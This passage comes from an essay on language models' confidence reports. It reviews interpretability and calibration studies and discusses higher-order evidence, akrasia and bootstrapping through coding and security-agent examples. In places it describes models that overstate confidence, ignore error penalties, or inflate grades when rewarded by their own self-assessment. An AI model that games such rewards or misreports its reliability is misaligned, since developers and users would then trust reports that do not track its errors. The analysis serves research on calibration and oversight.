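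The reply is weaker when different uses call for different readings. Suppose a coding model repairs 90% of bugs of a certain kind. A developer who reviews every patch can reasonably accept its claim that it can fix them. Another developer wants it to make ten repairs unsupervised, and all of them have to work. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the same claim would mislead her. Friends usually know each other's plans, but a model may have only a short request to go on, and it may give the same assurance to thousands of people.

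The model could instead report, "With access to the test suite, I fix about 90% of one-file Python bugs like this." This specifies the system, the kind of task and the success rate, so a developer could compare it with her log. Which bugs count as "like this" is still unclear, so the generality problem remains. If the model makes the shorter claim, its grounds need to support the meaning the listener is likely to act on. A model whose only evidence is that it sometimes succeeds isn't justified in telling the second developer "I can fix these bugs", even though in one sense it can.

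## Whether stated confidence is based on the model's internal signals

On competence views, only the signal model's "80%" is apt, because the habit model's doesn't depend on anything in the network that tracks error. For a report to be apt, the internal signal has to vary with the model's mistakes, and the report has to be based on that signal (the basing requirement).

On the most common account of basing, which is causal, a belief is based on whatever produces or sustains it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is needed because something can affect a belief without being its basis. Suppose an error signal makes a coding model write longer patches, and the model gives lower confidence to anything long. The signal affects the stated confidence only through length, so a padded patch would get low confidence even if it were correct. Some philosophers require instead that the thinker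 regard the basis as a good reason, which is hard to apply to a model. The causal account at least suggests an experiment, which is to change the signal while keeping the question and answer the same, and see whether the stated confidence changes.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to reach and keep its conclusions, and the information available to its self-assessment. For example, a coding model's internal activity might contain signs that a patch will fail. Those signs might lead the model to abandon the patch, to state 40% confidence in it instead of 90%, to do both, or to do neither.

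### Information the network contains

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten sets of tasks. They let each model answer freely, marked the answers right or wrong, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the network's internal activity. The classifier did best when it read the activity at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These are some of the AUROC values for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

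| Method | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, reading the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Classifier, reading the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on answers that the researchers had already marked, while the model judged its answers without such training. The gap between 0.85 and 0.74 therefore shows that the network contains more information about its errors than it reports, but it doesn't show how much more the model could report if it were trained to. The second row is relevant to confidence stated in advance, because the classifier did fairly well before the model had written anything.

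Orgad and colleagues' classifiers transferred poorly. A classifier trained on one set of tasks and tested on another rarely did better than the token scores, which require no training. Most of the transfer results were above 0.5, but the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success, so no result could fall below 0.5. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a skill. *Confidence is Not Competence* (Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) gives a more unified picture of the stage before an answer. The researchers found an ordered internal measure of how solvable a problem seems, and it appeared across model families and in mathematics, code, planning and logic.

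### Information that steers answers

A network can contain information that doesn't determine what it writes. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model for each question and had the classifier pick one. This made the answers more accurate, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question, including kinds the model answered correctly only occasionally.

Other information does seem to affect behaviour. Agolli describes a 2025 study in which Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues gave models advice that contradicted their answers. The probability a model had assigned to its answer predicted whether it would change the answer. Models changed their answers easily when that probability was below a certain level, but abruptly became resistant once it was higher.

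In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied when models choose not to answer. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured the models' confidence from their token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline much better than their difficulty or subject did. It behaved roughly as if it needed 77% confidence to answer. Although it declined more than half the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%.

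To test for a causal link, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activity in 25 high-confidence cases, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence cases, and added a multiple of the difference v to the activity r on new questions:

steered activity = r + α × v.

The model abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with α at its most negative, and 7.0% with α at its most positive. This is strong evidence that the added pattern controls abstention, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers had chosen the high and low cases by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded the probability it gave to abstaining. The pattern may therefore partly represent a readiness to abstain, in which case adding it would change the abstention rate even if it did not represent confidence.

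They also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction exactly. If C is its confidence in per cent, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was approximately

T = 1.8 × C − 97.6,

leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty. A model that followed the instruction would have T equal to C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the threshold was only 46%.

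Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached a much less favourable result. Their models gained one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. With confidence c, answering is worthwhile only if

c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, which means c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident, and if the penalty is 100, only when it is at least 99% confident. The models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

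Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence to decide for them whether to answer. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. They take such gains to show that the models had useful information about their uncertainty and failed to act on it. But even after the correction, all ten models scored below 0, the score for declining every question, so much of the gain could have come just from answering less often.

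The two results can be reconciled, because a model can abstain whenever its confidence is below some fixed level and still ignore the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues gave their models a threshold or a general warning to be careful, while Wang and colleagues left theirs to work out the threshold. Wording also strongly affects how often a model abstains. Gemma barely abstained under the first threshold instruction that Kumaran and colleagues tried, so they tested 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites further studies in which the way researchers offered the option to abstain had more effect than the stakes. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will abstain when it is unsure just because it did so under another prompt.

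The penalty experiment also doesn't settle whether stated confidence is based on the model's internal signals. It tests whether the model's decisions follow its stated confidence, but a model might report its chances on good grounds and still decide badly, as a gambler can know the odds are bad and still bet.

### Information that reaches the report

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might assess an answer while producing it and retrieve that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for retrieval, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They focused on the model's state at the line break just after the answer, which can't depend on a later request for confidence because a language model processes text in order.

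Their strongest experiment swapped these states between questions. When they replaced the state after a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the model stated lower confidence, although the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised its stated confidence. Control swaps between answers with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts. This is close to an ideal test of whether stated confidence is based on the internal state, because it changes that state and leaves everything else the same.

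The researchers also traced how information reaches the confidence figure by preventing one position in the text from drawing on another. Blocking the position that produces the figure from drawing on the question and answer changed the figure about 10% of the time, no more than in a control condition. Blocking it from drawing on the line break changed the figure about 21% of the time. This worked only with a short prompt. With a longer one, the information may have travelled through the words in between. Most figures stayed the same even when the line break was blocked, so the stored assessment is probably not the only source.

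The stored assessment also contained information beyond the token probabilities. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38%. But Gemma's stated confidence was no better than the average token probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Gemma's stated confidence is therefore based at least partly on an internal signal, and that signal tracks error moderately well.

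Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, describe a disconnection instead. They studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. From the internal activity, they could predict both how often a model answered a question correctly and how confident it said it was. Each prediction used a direction in the network's activity, that is, a particular weighted combination of its internal values. They compared the two directions a and b by their cosine similarity,

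cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the model they describe most fully, the similarity stayed below 0.04 throughout the network. They conclude that the information needed for accurate reports is present but doesn't get into the reports.

The geometry alone doesn't establish this. A later part of the network could read the accuracy signal along one direction and write a confidence figure along another. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost always close to right angles, so a low value is expected by default. The practical result is stronger evidence. Reading off the internal estimate of accuracy and pushing the stated confidence towards it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, so information in the network was clearly missing from the reports.

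They also found that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned when a model only rated its chances, with a similarity of up to 0.26, but opposed when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a rating of an existing answer and used a larger model in most of their experiments, so the two studies may describe different situations.

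Part of a model's stated confidence may come from components that have little to do with accuracy. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied wrong answers that two small models, Qwen and Llama, had rated highly. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and selected the cases in which confidence fell sharply when it should have risen. They then compared the network's activity with the wrong and correct answers and identified a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raised stated confidence. Adjusting ten of them cut the calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama.

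This shows that a report can be based on something other than the model's internal signals. The adjusted reports may not have been based on those signals either, because lowering every figure to the model's average success rate would also bring the calibration error close to zero, as with the model that reports "70%" for everything.

Two more general findings suggest that little internal information reaches models' reports. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how firmly models word their claims with how consistently they repeat them when asked again. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. According to Agolli, Jack Lindsey tested in 2025 whether models can access their internal states by adding the activity pattern for a known concept to a model's processing and asking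 the model about its own state. The best models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the most favourable conditions. A model that usually misses an implanted concept might still report its confidence well, since the two tasks could use different mechanisms, but the result counts against assuming that models can report whatever their networks contain.

### Whether training can create the competence

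*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* hypothesizes that models already have a weak capacity for self-evaluation and that training connects it to their confidence reports. But training could also teach a model to write "40%" for arithmetic and "85%" for trivia, which could improve its reports without making them respond to anything about its own answers.

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to report confidence. They asked a model each question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They converted this consistency into a probability, based on how often answers with similar consistency were correct, and trained the model to state that probability. The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on general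 knowledge, mathematics and trivia together.

| Questions | AUROC before / after | Calibration error before / after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (trained) | 0.52 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.04 |
| Mathematics (trained) | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.06 |
| Trivia (trained) | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.42 / 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.10 / 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.23 / 0.18 |
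| Law (new) | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.20 |

The answers did not become more accurate, so the gains came from the confidence reports. AUROC also rose within each subject, which shows that the model was not just giving one confidence figure for all questions in a subject such as mathematics, since that would leave AUROC at 0.5. The gains were smaller on new subjects. In law, the gain in AUROC was not statistically significant, and calibration got worse on questions about common misconceptions.

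Transfer to new subjects helps distinguish the two explanations. A model that has learned to read a signal of its own uncertainty should be able to use it on medical questions it never trained on. A model that has only learned which confidence figures suit certain kinds of mathematics problem has nothing to apply there. But the test is inconclusive. A model may transfer by relying on superficial cues, such as an obscure name in the question, that indicate difficulty in every subject. A model that does read its own uncertainty may fail to transfer because it can do so only in some subjects, or because an unfamiliar format hides the ability.

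Steyvers and colleagues also tested transfer between tasks. In a second task, the model saw two questions and picked the one it was more likely to answer correctly. A person who could judge her chances on each question could do this by comparing the two judgements. But training the model on single questions didn't reliably improve its comparisons, nor did training on comparisons reliably improve the confidence it stated on single questions. This suggests that the model had learned two separate routines. Training on both tasks raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.63 to 0.66 in law. These gains show better transfer to new subjects, but not to a new kind of task, because the model had practised both kinds.

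Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked what a trained confidence estimate actually follows. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering, the probability they would give to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Before training, stated confidence had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04), while afterwards the trained estimate had a correlation of 0.73 on topics held back from training. They then compared the estimate with the model's consistency, defined for a question with M options as

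consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the options. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. If the 97% is on a wrong option, its probability of being right is only 1%.

The estimates followed accuracy on questions close to the training material and consistency on more distant ones. For one Qwen model trained on some medical topics and tested on others, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and they were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test topics were much like the training topics, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. During training, the estimates began to follow consistency before they followed accuracy, and only the link with consistency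 carried over to other sets of questions.

So the ability that transfers is sensitivity to whether the model is split between answers. A report based on this signal is better than one made out of habit, but it can't warn of errors the model makes when it strongly favors one answer. Steyvers and colleagues' training method may have the same limit, because they derived their target figures from consistency. Yax and colleagues read the estimates through an added component instead of asking for a figure in words, and their training left the networks unable to answer the questions. Their result is therefore better described as a gauge built from a copy of the model than as a model that can assess its own limits.

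### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A reward that counts only right answers gives a model no reason to report its confidence accurately. Subtracting a Brier penalty changes this. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence:

reward = y − (c − y)².

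If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the best figure to state is p. But a model now also gains by making p larger, so it has no incentive to give bad answers just because they are easy to rate. The extra reward for distinguishing likelier answers from less likely ones can be small. If 60 of 100 answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other 40 have a 40% chance, the average reward is 0.55 per answer for stating those figures and 0.49 for writing "70%" every time. A model can therefore get most of the reward by habitually stating the same figure, and the formula doesn't require it to use any particular signal to get the rest.

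Experiments on training models to abstain show that a reward can produce narrower behaviour than its designers want. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that even when the prompt stated a confidence threshold during reinforcement learning, the trained model's decisions didn't respond to it. In another study, a single model was told the penalty for errors but responded to it only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than an externally applied threshold. That training taught each model when to abstain under one penalty, which is useful, but not how to weigh its confidence against whatever penalty is set. In a third study, training could end with a model that always abstained.

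### When competence comes from a failing memory

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, which weakened models in different ways, also found that partial or outdated memory led to much stronger overconfidence than either complete ignorance or reliance on supplied evidence. In some narrow ranges of damage, models lost much of their ability but stayed highly confident.

One explanation is that a model's stated confidence depends on something like familiarity. If a library was absent from the model's training data, the familiarity signal would be weak and the model would state low confidence. But if the model has learned the library's name and half its functions, the signal may be nearly as strong as if it had learned them all. Stated confidence would then be based on a signal in the network, but would track error only while the model's knowledge is sound. If a library's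 functions change after a coding model's training ends, the model may still state 90% confidence in repairs involving that library as those repairs begin to fail. A calibration test run before the change would not reveal the problem to the developer.

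## What to do when a model's self-assessment conflicts with its answer

A developer could warn a coding model that its repairs involving a changed library now usually fail. The model might accept the warning and still stand by its latest patch. Agolli describes a similar conflict. An AI agent traces how a library function handles input from an untrusted user, and soundly infers that an attacker could use the function to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator finds no particular mistake, and in this case the warning is misleading. The agent accepts the warning and judges its own conclusion unjustified, but still believes it.

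### Evidence about one's own reasoning

The source code is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether the function is safe, while the warning is higher-order evidence, which concerns whether the agent reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who correctly calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves pilots feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

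Hypoxia has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but Aisha would be reckless to ignore the risk that she has it. She has to doubt whether her belief about the fuel was ever reasonable, whereas someone who hears that red lamps are shining on a wall can still think her earlier belief about its colour was reasonable. A colleague on the ground with the same figures doesn't share Aisha's reason for doubt, because he has no reason to worry about hypoxia. Similarly, a warning about one model's reasoning may give a different model no reason to doubt the same conclusion.

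Epistemic akrasia is believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it. A model that labels a guess "30% sure" is not akratic, because it can consistently offer a guess and rate it low. Nor is a model akratic just because it writes "the function is unsafe" after one prompt and "my analysis doesn't justify that" after another. Agolli would attribute both attitudes to an agent only if it used the conclusion as a premise in its further work, while using the adverse judgement to decide how to report the finding and whether to ask for verification.

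### Which attitude should give way

Many philosophers think akrasia is always irrational. Even if they are right, an agent could escape akrasia by giving up either the belief or the judgement.

On defeat views, Aisha should give up her belief, because the warning removes its justification even if the warning is misleading. Otherwise she could argue that she reached the conclusion her evidence supports, so the altitude can't be affecting her. Defenders of defeat usually block this reasoning by saying that she must set her calculation aside when she judges how far to trust it. But then she has to ignore good evidence, because if her readings guarantee that she has enough fuel, they still guarantee it after she learns about the hypoxia.

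On the right-reason view, the model should give up the judgement that its answer is irrational. Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that a mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality. Suppose a model's evidence requires it to believe that the function is unsafe, but also permits it to judge that belief irrational. To be fully rational, the model must hold the required belief. But if it also judged that belief irrational, it would be akratic, and so not fully rational. The evidence therefore can't permit that judgement.

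Titelbaum argues that rules about evidence must have an exception for falsehoods about what rationality requires, even when a trusted expert asserts them. He imagines a rule that people should believe what experts tell them, and an expert who says that it is irrational to believe experts. Anyone who followed the rule would believe the expert while thinking that belief irrational.

Titelbaum's thesis covers mistakes about what a given body of evidence supports, but not mistakes about what evidence one has. If a model wrongly suspects that part of the source code dropped out of its context window, the thesis doesn't imply that the suspicion is irrational. Titelbaum also offers the thesis as a way to evaluate states of mind, not as a procedure to follow. An agent that has reasoned badly may find its conclusion as compelling as an agent that has reasoned well does, so telling both to trust good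 reasoning won't help them.

Level-splitters think both attitudes can stay. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that defeat views lead to conflicting rules. One rule tells Aisha to believe what her gauges show, and another tells her to suspend judgement. Ranking the rules only moves the problem, because she could also get misleading evidence about the ranking. A single master rule for every situation would be too complex to grasp. And if no evidence could defeat that rule, it is unclear why evidence should defeat the ordinary ones. She concludes that a belief can remain justified despite what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. (Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, and Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, defend defeat against her.)

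Brian Weatherson accepts the akratic result. He holds that someone in this position should believe the claim and also believe that she has most reason not to believe it. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz illustrate a problem with this view through the case of Anton, an anaesthetist who correctly works out that his patient needs dose B. The hospital chef then confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors in this state choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were in fact harmless. If level-splitting is right, Anton can think that his confidence is probably irrational but that B is the right dose anyway, and go ahead and give it, which seems as reckless as Aisha flying on.

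### Confidence that matches expected reliability

Anton doesn't have to choose between believing in dose B and dropping it, because he can be 60% confident. Roger White discussed a general rule of this kind in 2009. When a person draws a conclusion, her confidence in it should equal her expected reliability,

expected reliability = Σ_r r × P(her reliability is r).

If Anton thought it equally likely that the mushrooms leave doctors 50% or 90% reliable, he should be 70% confident.

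Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, uses "calibrationism" for views on which an agent's confidence should match its expected reliability, assessed independently of the reasoning in question. She distinguishes a version that starts from the agent's own judgement from one that starts from what the evidence supports. Suppose an agent with an expected reliability of 60% concludes that a function is unsafe, but the code actually supports the conclusion that it is safe. The agent should be 60% confident that the function is unsafe on the first version, and 60% confident that it is safe on the second.

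Schoenfield objects that the first version makes rationality too easy to achieve. An agent could misread the code completely and still be fully rational if it had the right level of confidence in its wrong conclusion. Sliwa and Horowitz reject that version for a similar reason. In their example, Anton's colleague Anna misreads the same medical evidence, chooses dose A and then becomes 60% confident in A, and they want to say that she is less rational than Anton. They defend the second version, but Schoenfield finds it unmotivated because it requires an agent that has misread the code to become fairly confident of the conclusion it has just rejected.

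The first version of the rule is easier to follow for a model that has to state a figure, because the model needs only a success rate and not a separate way to find out what the evidence supports. But a careless model can follow it too, so following it can't be all there is to justification. The rule also has the generality problem, because it doesn't specify which class of cases the success rate should come from.

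Even the second version allows a mild form of akrasia. Anton knows that the rational confidence in dose B is 60% if his evidence favours B and 40% if it favours A. If he is 60% sure that it favours B, the average of the figures he thinks might be rational is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

So his 60% confidence is higher than his best estimate of what it should be. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this because some uncertainty about one's own rationality seems reasonable.

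### Whether an agent could tell which warnings to ignore

Whichever theory of rationality is right, there is a practical case for dropping an answer when the model's self-assessment indicates that it is unreliable. A model that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones can either keep all the answers it has warnings about or drop them all. If the warnings are usually right, dropping them all is better.

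According to Agolli, Lasonen-Aarnio uses much the same reasoning in later work to explain what is wrong with someone who ignores such warnings, even if her belief is justified. Lasonen-Aarnio evaluates a disposition by how often it leads to success compared with the other dispositions the person could have had. The best disposition would be to heed only accurate warnings, but she thinks people normally can't do this. A climber who double-checked her equipment only when she had made a mistake, for example, would have to be sensitive to a mistake she hadn't noticed.

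Agolli argues that this reasoning can fail for an AI agent. The process that determines whether the agent keeps a conclusion might use an internal signal of sound reasoning that the process assessing the conclusion can't access. The agent could then be sensitive to an error that its self-assessment misses. In Sosa's terms, it might be competent at keeping good conclusions without reflective knowledge that they are good.

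### A thousand warned conclusions

Agolli imagines an agent that has reached 1,000 conclusions and an evaluator that has warned it about every one. In 100 cases the reasoning was sound and the conclusion is well-founded, and the other 900 conclusions are ill-founded. The agent scores 1 for keeping a well-founded conclusion, −1 for keeping an ill-founded one, and 0 for giving one up.

Giving up every conclusion scores 0, and keeping every conclusion scores 100 − 900 = −800. Suppose the agent has a signal that is present for 95% of well-founded conclusions and 5% of ill-founded ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded ones, and scores 95 − 45 = 50.

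The self-assessment can't use this signal. It relies on a different clue, such as a fallible check on one step of the reasoning, and is positive about a conclusion only if that check is favourable.

| Signal | Check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
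| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

Letting the self-assessment veto the agent's conclusions would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases (it correctly approves 40 conclusions and correctly rejects 880). A veto changes the result only where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them.

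Most of the self-assessment's success comes from cases where a veto would make no difference. It correctly rejects 880 conclusions, but the agent gives up 836 of them anyway. The disputed cases are unusual because the signal is present in all of them, and it is much more common when the reasoning is sound. A good overall record therefore doesn't show how well the self-assessment does when it would overrule the agent.

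The example doesn't show that agents should generally resist their own criticism. With 900 ill-founded conclusions and 100 well-founded ones, following the signal is better than giving up every conclusion only if the signal is more than nine times as likely in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones. In the example it is 19 times as likely, which would be hard to achieve in practice. The result also depends on the scoring. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as keeping a well-founded one did good, it would be better to give up all 101 disputed conclusions.

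Stating a degree of confidence would remove some of the conflict. Given only the evaluator's warning, the right confidence in one of the disputed conclusions is 10%. Adding the unfavourable check lowers it to 6%, and adding the signal raises it to 56%. Each figure matches the success rate given the information included. On Tang's theory, 56% is justified if the signal is among the agent's grounds. Agolli leaves open whether a signal that can't inform the self-assessment counts as evidence the agent has.

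The self-assessment is useful even when it shouldn't be enough to rule out a conclusion. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions to other investigators, with the same scoring, and can first have a report verified, which deducts 0.2 from its score, and withheld if it is ill-founded. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked scores 13, while verifying them first scores 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment supports, verification doesn't gain enough to justify the deduction. The agent does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions for its own work and has them checked before anyone else relies on them.

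### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers could try to remove such conflicts by rewarding a model whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. But the model could earn this reward without reasoning any better, either by dropping any conclusion its self-assessment rejects or by approving every conclusion it reaches.

Agolli contrasts the security case with an auditing agent that infers from two ledger entries with the same identifier that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and in its self-assessment the agent correctly judges the conclusion unsupported. Both agents keep a conclusion they judge unjustified, but the auditing agent should drop its conclusion, while the security agent needs a better-informed self-assessment.

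Counting conflicts across many cases doesn't help either. Imagine two agents that each receive 1,000 warnings, each about a different conclusion, and 900 of the warnings are accurate. Each agent keeps 140 of its conclusions, though its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. For the first agent, 95 of the 140 are well-founded, and for the second only 45 are. If training teaches each self-assessment to approve exactly the conclusions its agent keeps, the number of correct assessments rises from 900 to 950 for the first agent and falls from 900 to 850 for the second. A developer who measured only agreement would think she had improved both agents, because each self-assessment now agrees perfectly with its agent's answers.

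Training for agreement can also destroy useful information. In the example of 1,000, the self-assessment rejected 101 of the conclusions the agent kept, and 44 of those were ill-founded. Of the 39 kept conclusions it approved, only one was ill-founded. A self-assessment that always repeated the agent's decision couldn't show which conclusions were riskier. In a real model, a rise in conflicts might be a good sign, because a better self-assessment can detect mistakes before the rest of the system learns to respond to them.

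No study has trained a model specifically for agreement between its conclusions and its judgements about whether they are justified, but related experiments give some reason to worry. Agolli cites a 2024 study by Jie Huang and colleagues in which models that reviewed their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. In a 2025 study by David Africa and Hans Ting, models that were rewarded according to their own grades gave themselves higher grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate.

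Agolli proposes that a self-assessment should always be able to prompt further checking, but should be able to block a conclusion only if there is evidence that this helps separate good reasoning from bad among the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep. The self-assessment should also have access to reliable signals that guide the agent's decisions, and have its own checks whose results can conflict with those signals.

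### What experiments have yet to show

Agolli grants that no experiment has shown that any real system has the combination of abilities in the example. The experiments on internal signals measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. A model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, or a false one by sound reasoning from misleading information. No one has shown either that a signal of sound reasoning keeps guiding a model after a credible warning while staying unavailable to its self-assessment. When Kumaran and colleagues swapped internal states in Gemma, its stated confidence changed, so at least some internal information reaches a model's reports.

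A direct test would need investigations whose soundness researchers already know, and warnings that vary in accuracy. Researchers could change the internal signal while keeping the warning the same. If the model uses separate processes to choose which conclusions to keep and to assess them, this should change its choices but not its assessments. Changing the evaluator's record should change its assessments but not its choices, at least where the signal is strong. Even if the two processes don't reflect the beliefs of a single agent, developers would still have to decide which output should take precedence.

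### Why a model can't vouch for itself

A model might try to judge its reliability by checking its own record. Suppose Anton calculates doses for ten patients after eating the frittata and, as level-splitting permits, stays highly confident in every answer. He then counts all ten as correct. If he were 60% reliable, the chance of getting all ten right would be only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so he concludes that the mushrooms didn't affect him. But he never checked any of the doses independently. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping, and Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen discussed it in the early 2000s.

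Sliwa and Horowitz point out that simple reliabilism also seems to allow bootstrapping. If a reliable process justifies beliefs without any evidence that it is reliable, a person could use the process repeatedly, count each result as true and infer that the process is reliable. Goldman's condition about defeaters blocks this inference when the person has evidence against the process, as Anton does. Sliwa and Horowitz's own rule blocks it too, because Anton would be only 60% confident in each dose and so would expect about six of the ten to be right.

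Bootstrapping fails because the result would be the same whether or not the faculty worked. If a model marks its answers with the same faculty that produced them, and so approves them all, then

P(all marked right | reliable) = P(all marked right | unreliable) = 1,

and the perfect score is no evidence either way. A second look can be informative if it doesn't repeat all of the first one's errors. Suppose a fresh copy of a model approves 90% of good patches and 70% of bad ones. Its approval would then raise the probability that a patch is good from 50% to about 56%. But someone has to find out those two rates by checking patches in another way.

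Demanding an independent check on every method would lead to scepticism, because each check would need a check of its own. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore suggest trusting one's own reasoning by default until there is evidence against it. For many models, the experiments on overconfidence already provide such evidence.

An outside record compares a model's conclusions with facts that people establish without relying on its judgement. For a patch, these could be the results of tests the developer wrote herself, and for a security report, the results of attempts to exploit the function on an isolated machine. Using such a record isn't bootstrapping, even if the model itself uses it in a self-assessment. If the record showed that the conclusions the model keeps after a warning are usually well-founded, the model could properly count having kept a conclusion as evidence for that conclusion.

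To decide whether to discard conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, the developer needs to know how often those disputed conclusions are well-founded. If 57 of 101 are, the success rate is 56%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so she can't be confident that the true rate is above half. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 400 disputed cases, or about 4,000 warned conclusions at the rate in the example. She also has to check some of the disputed conclusions, because she can't learn how many were well-founded if her system discards them all.
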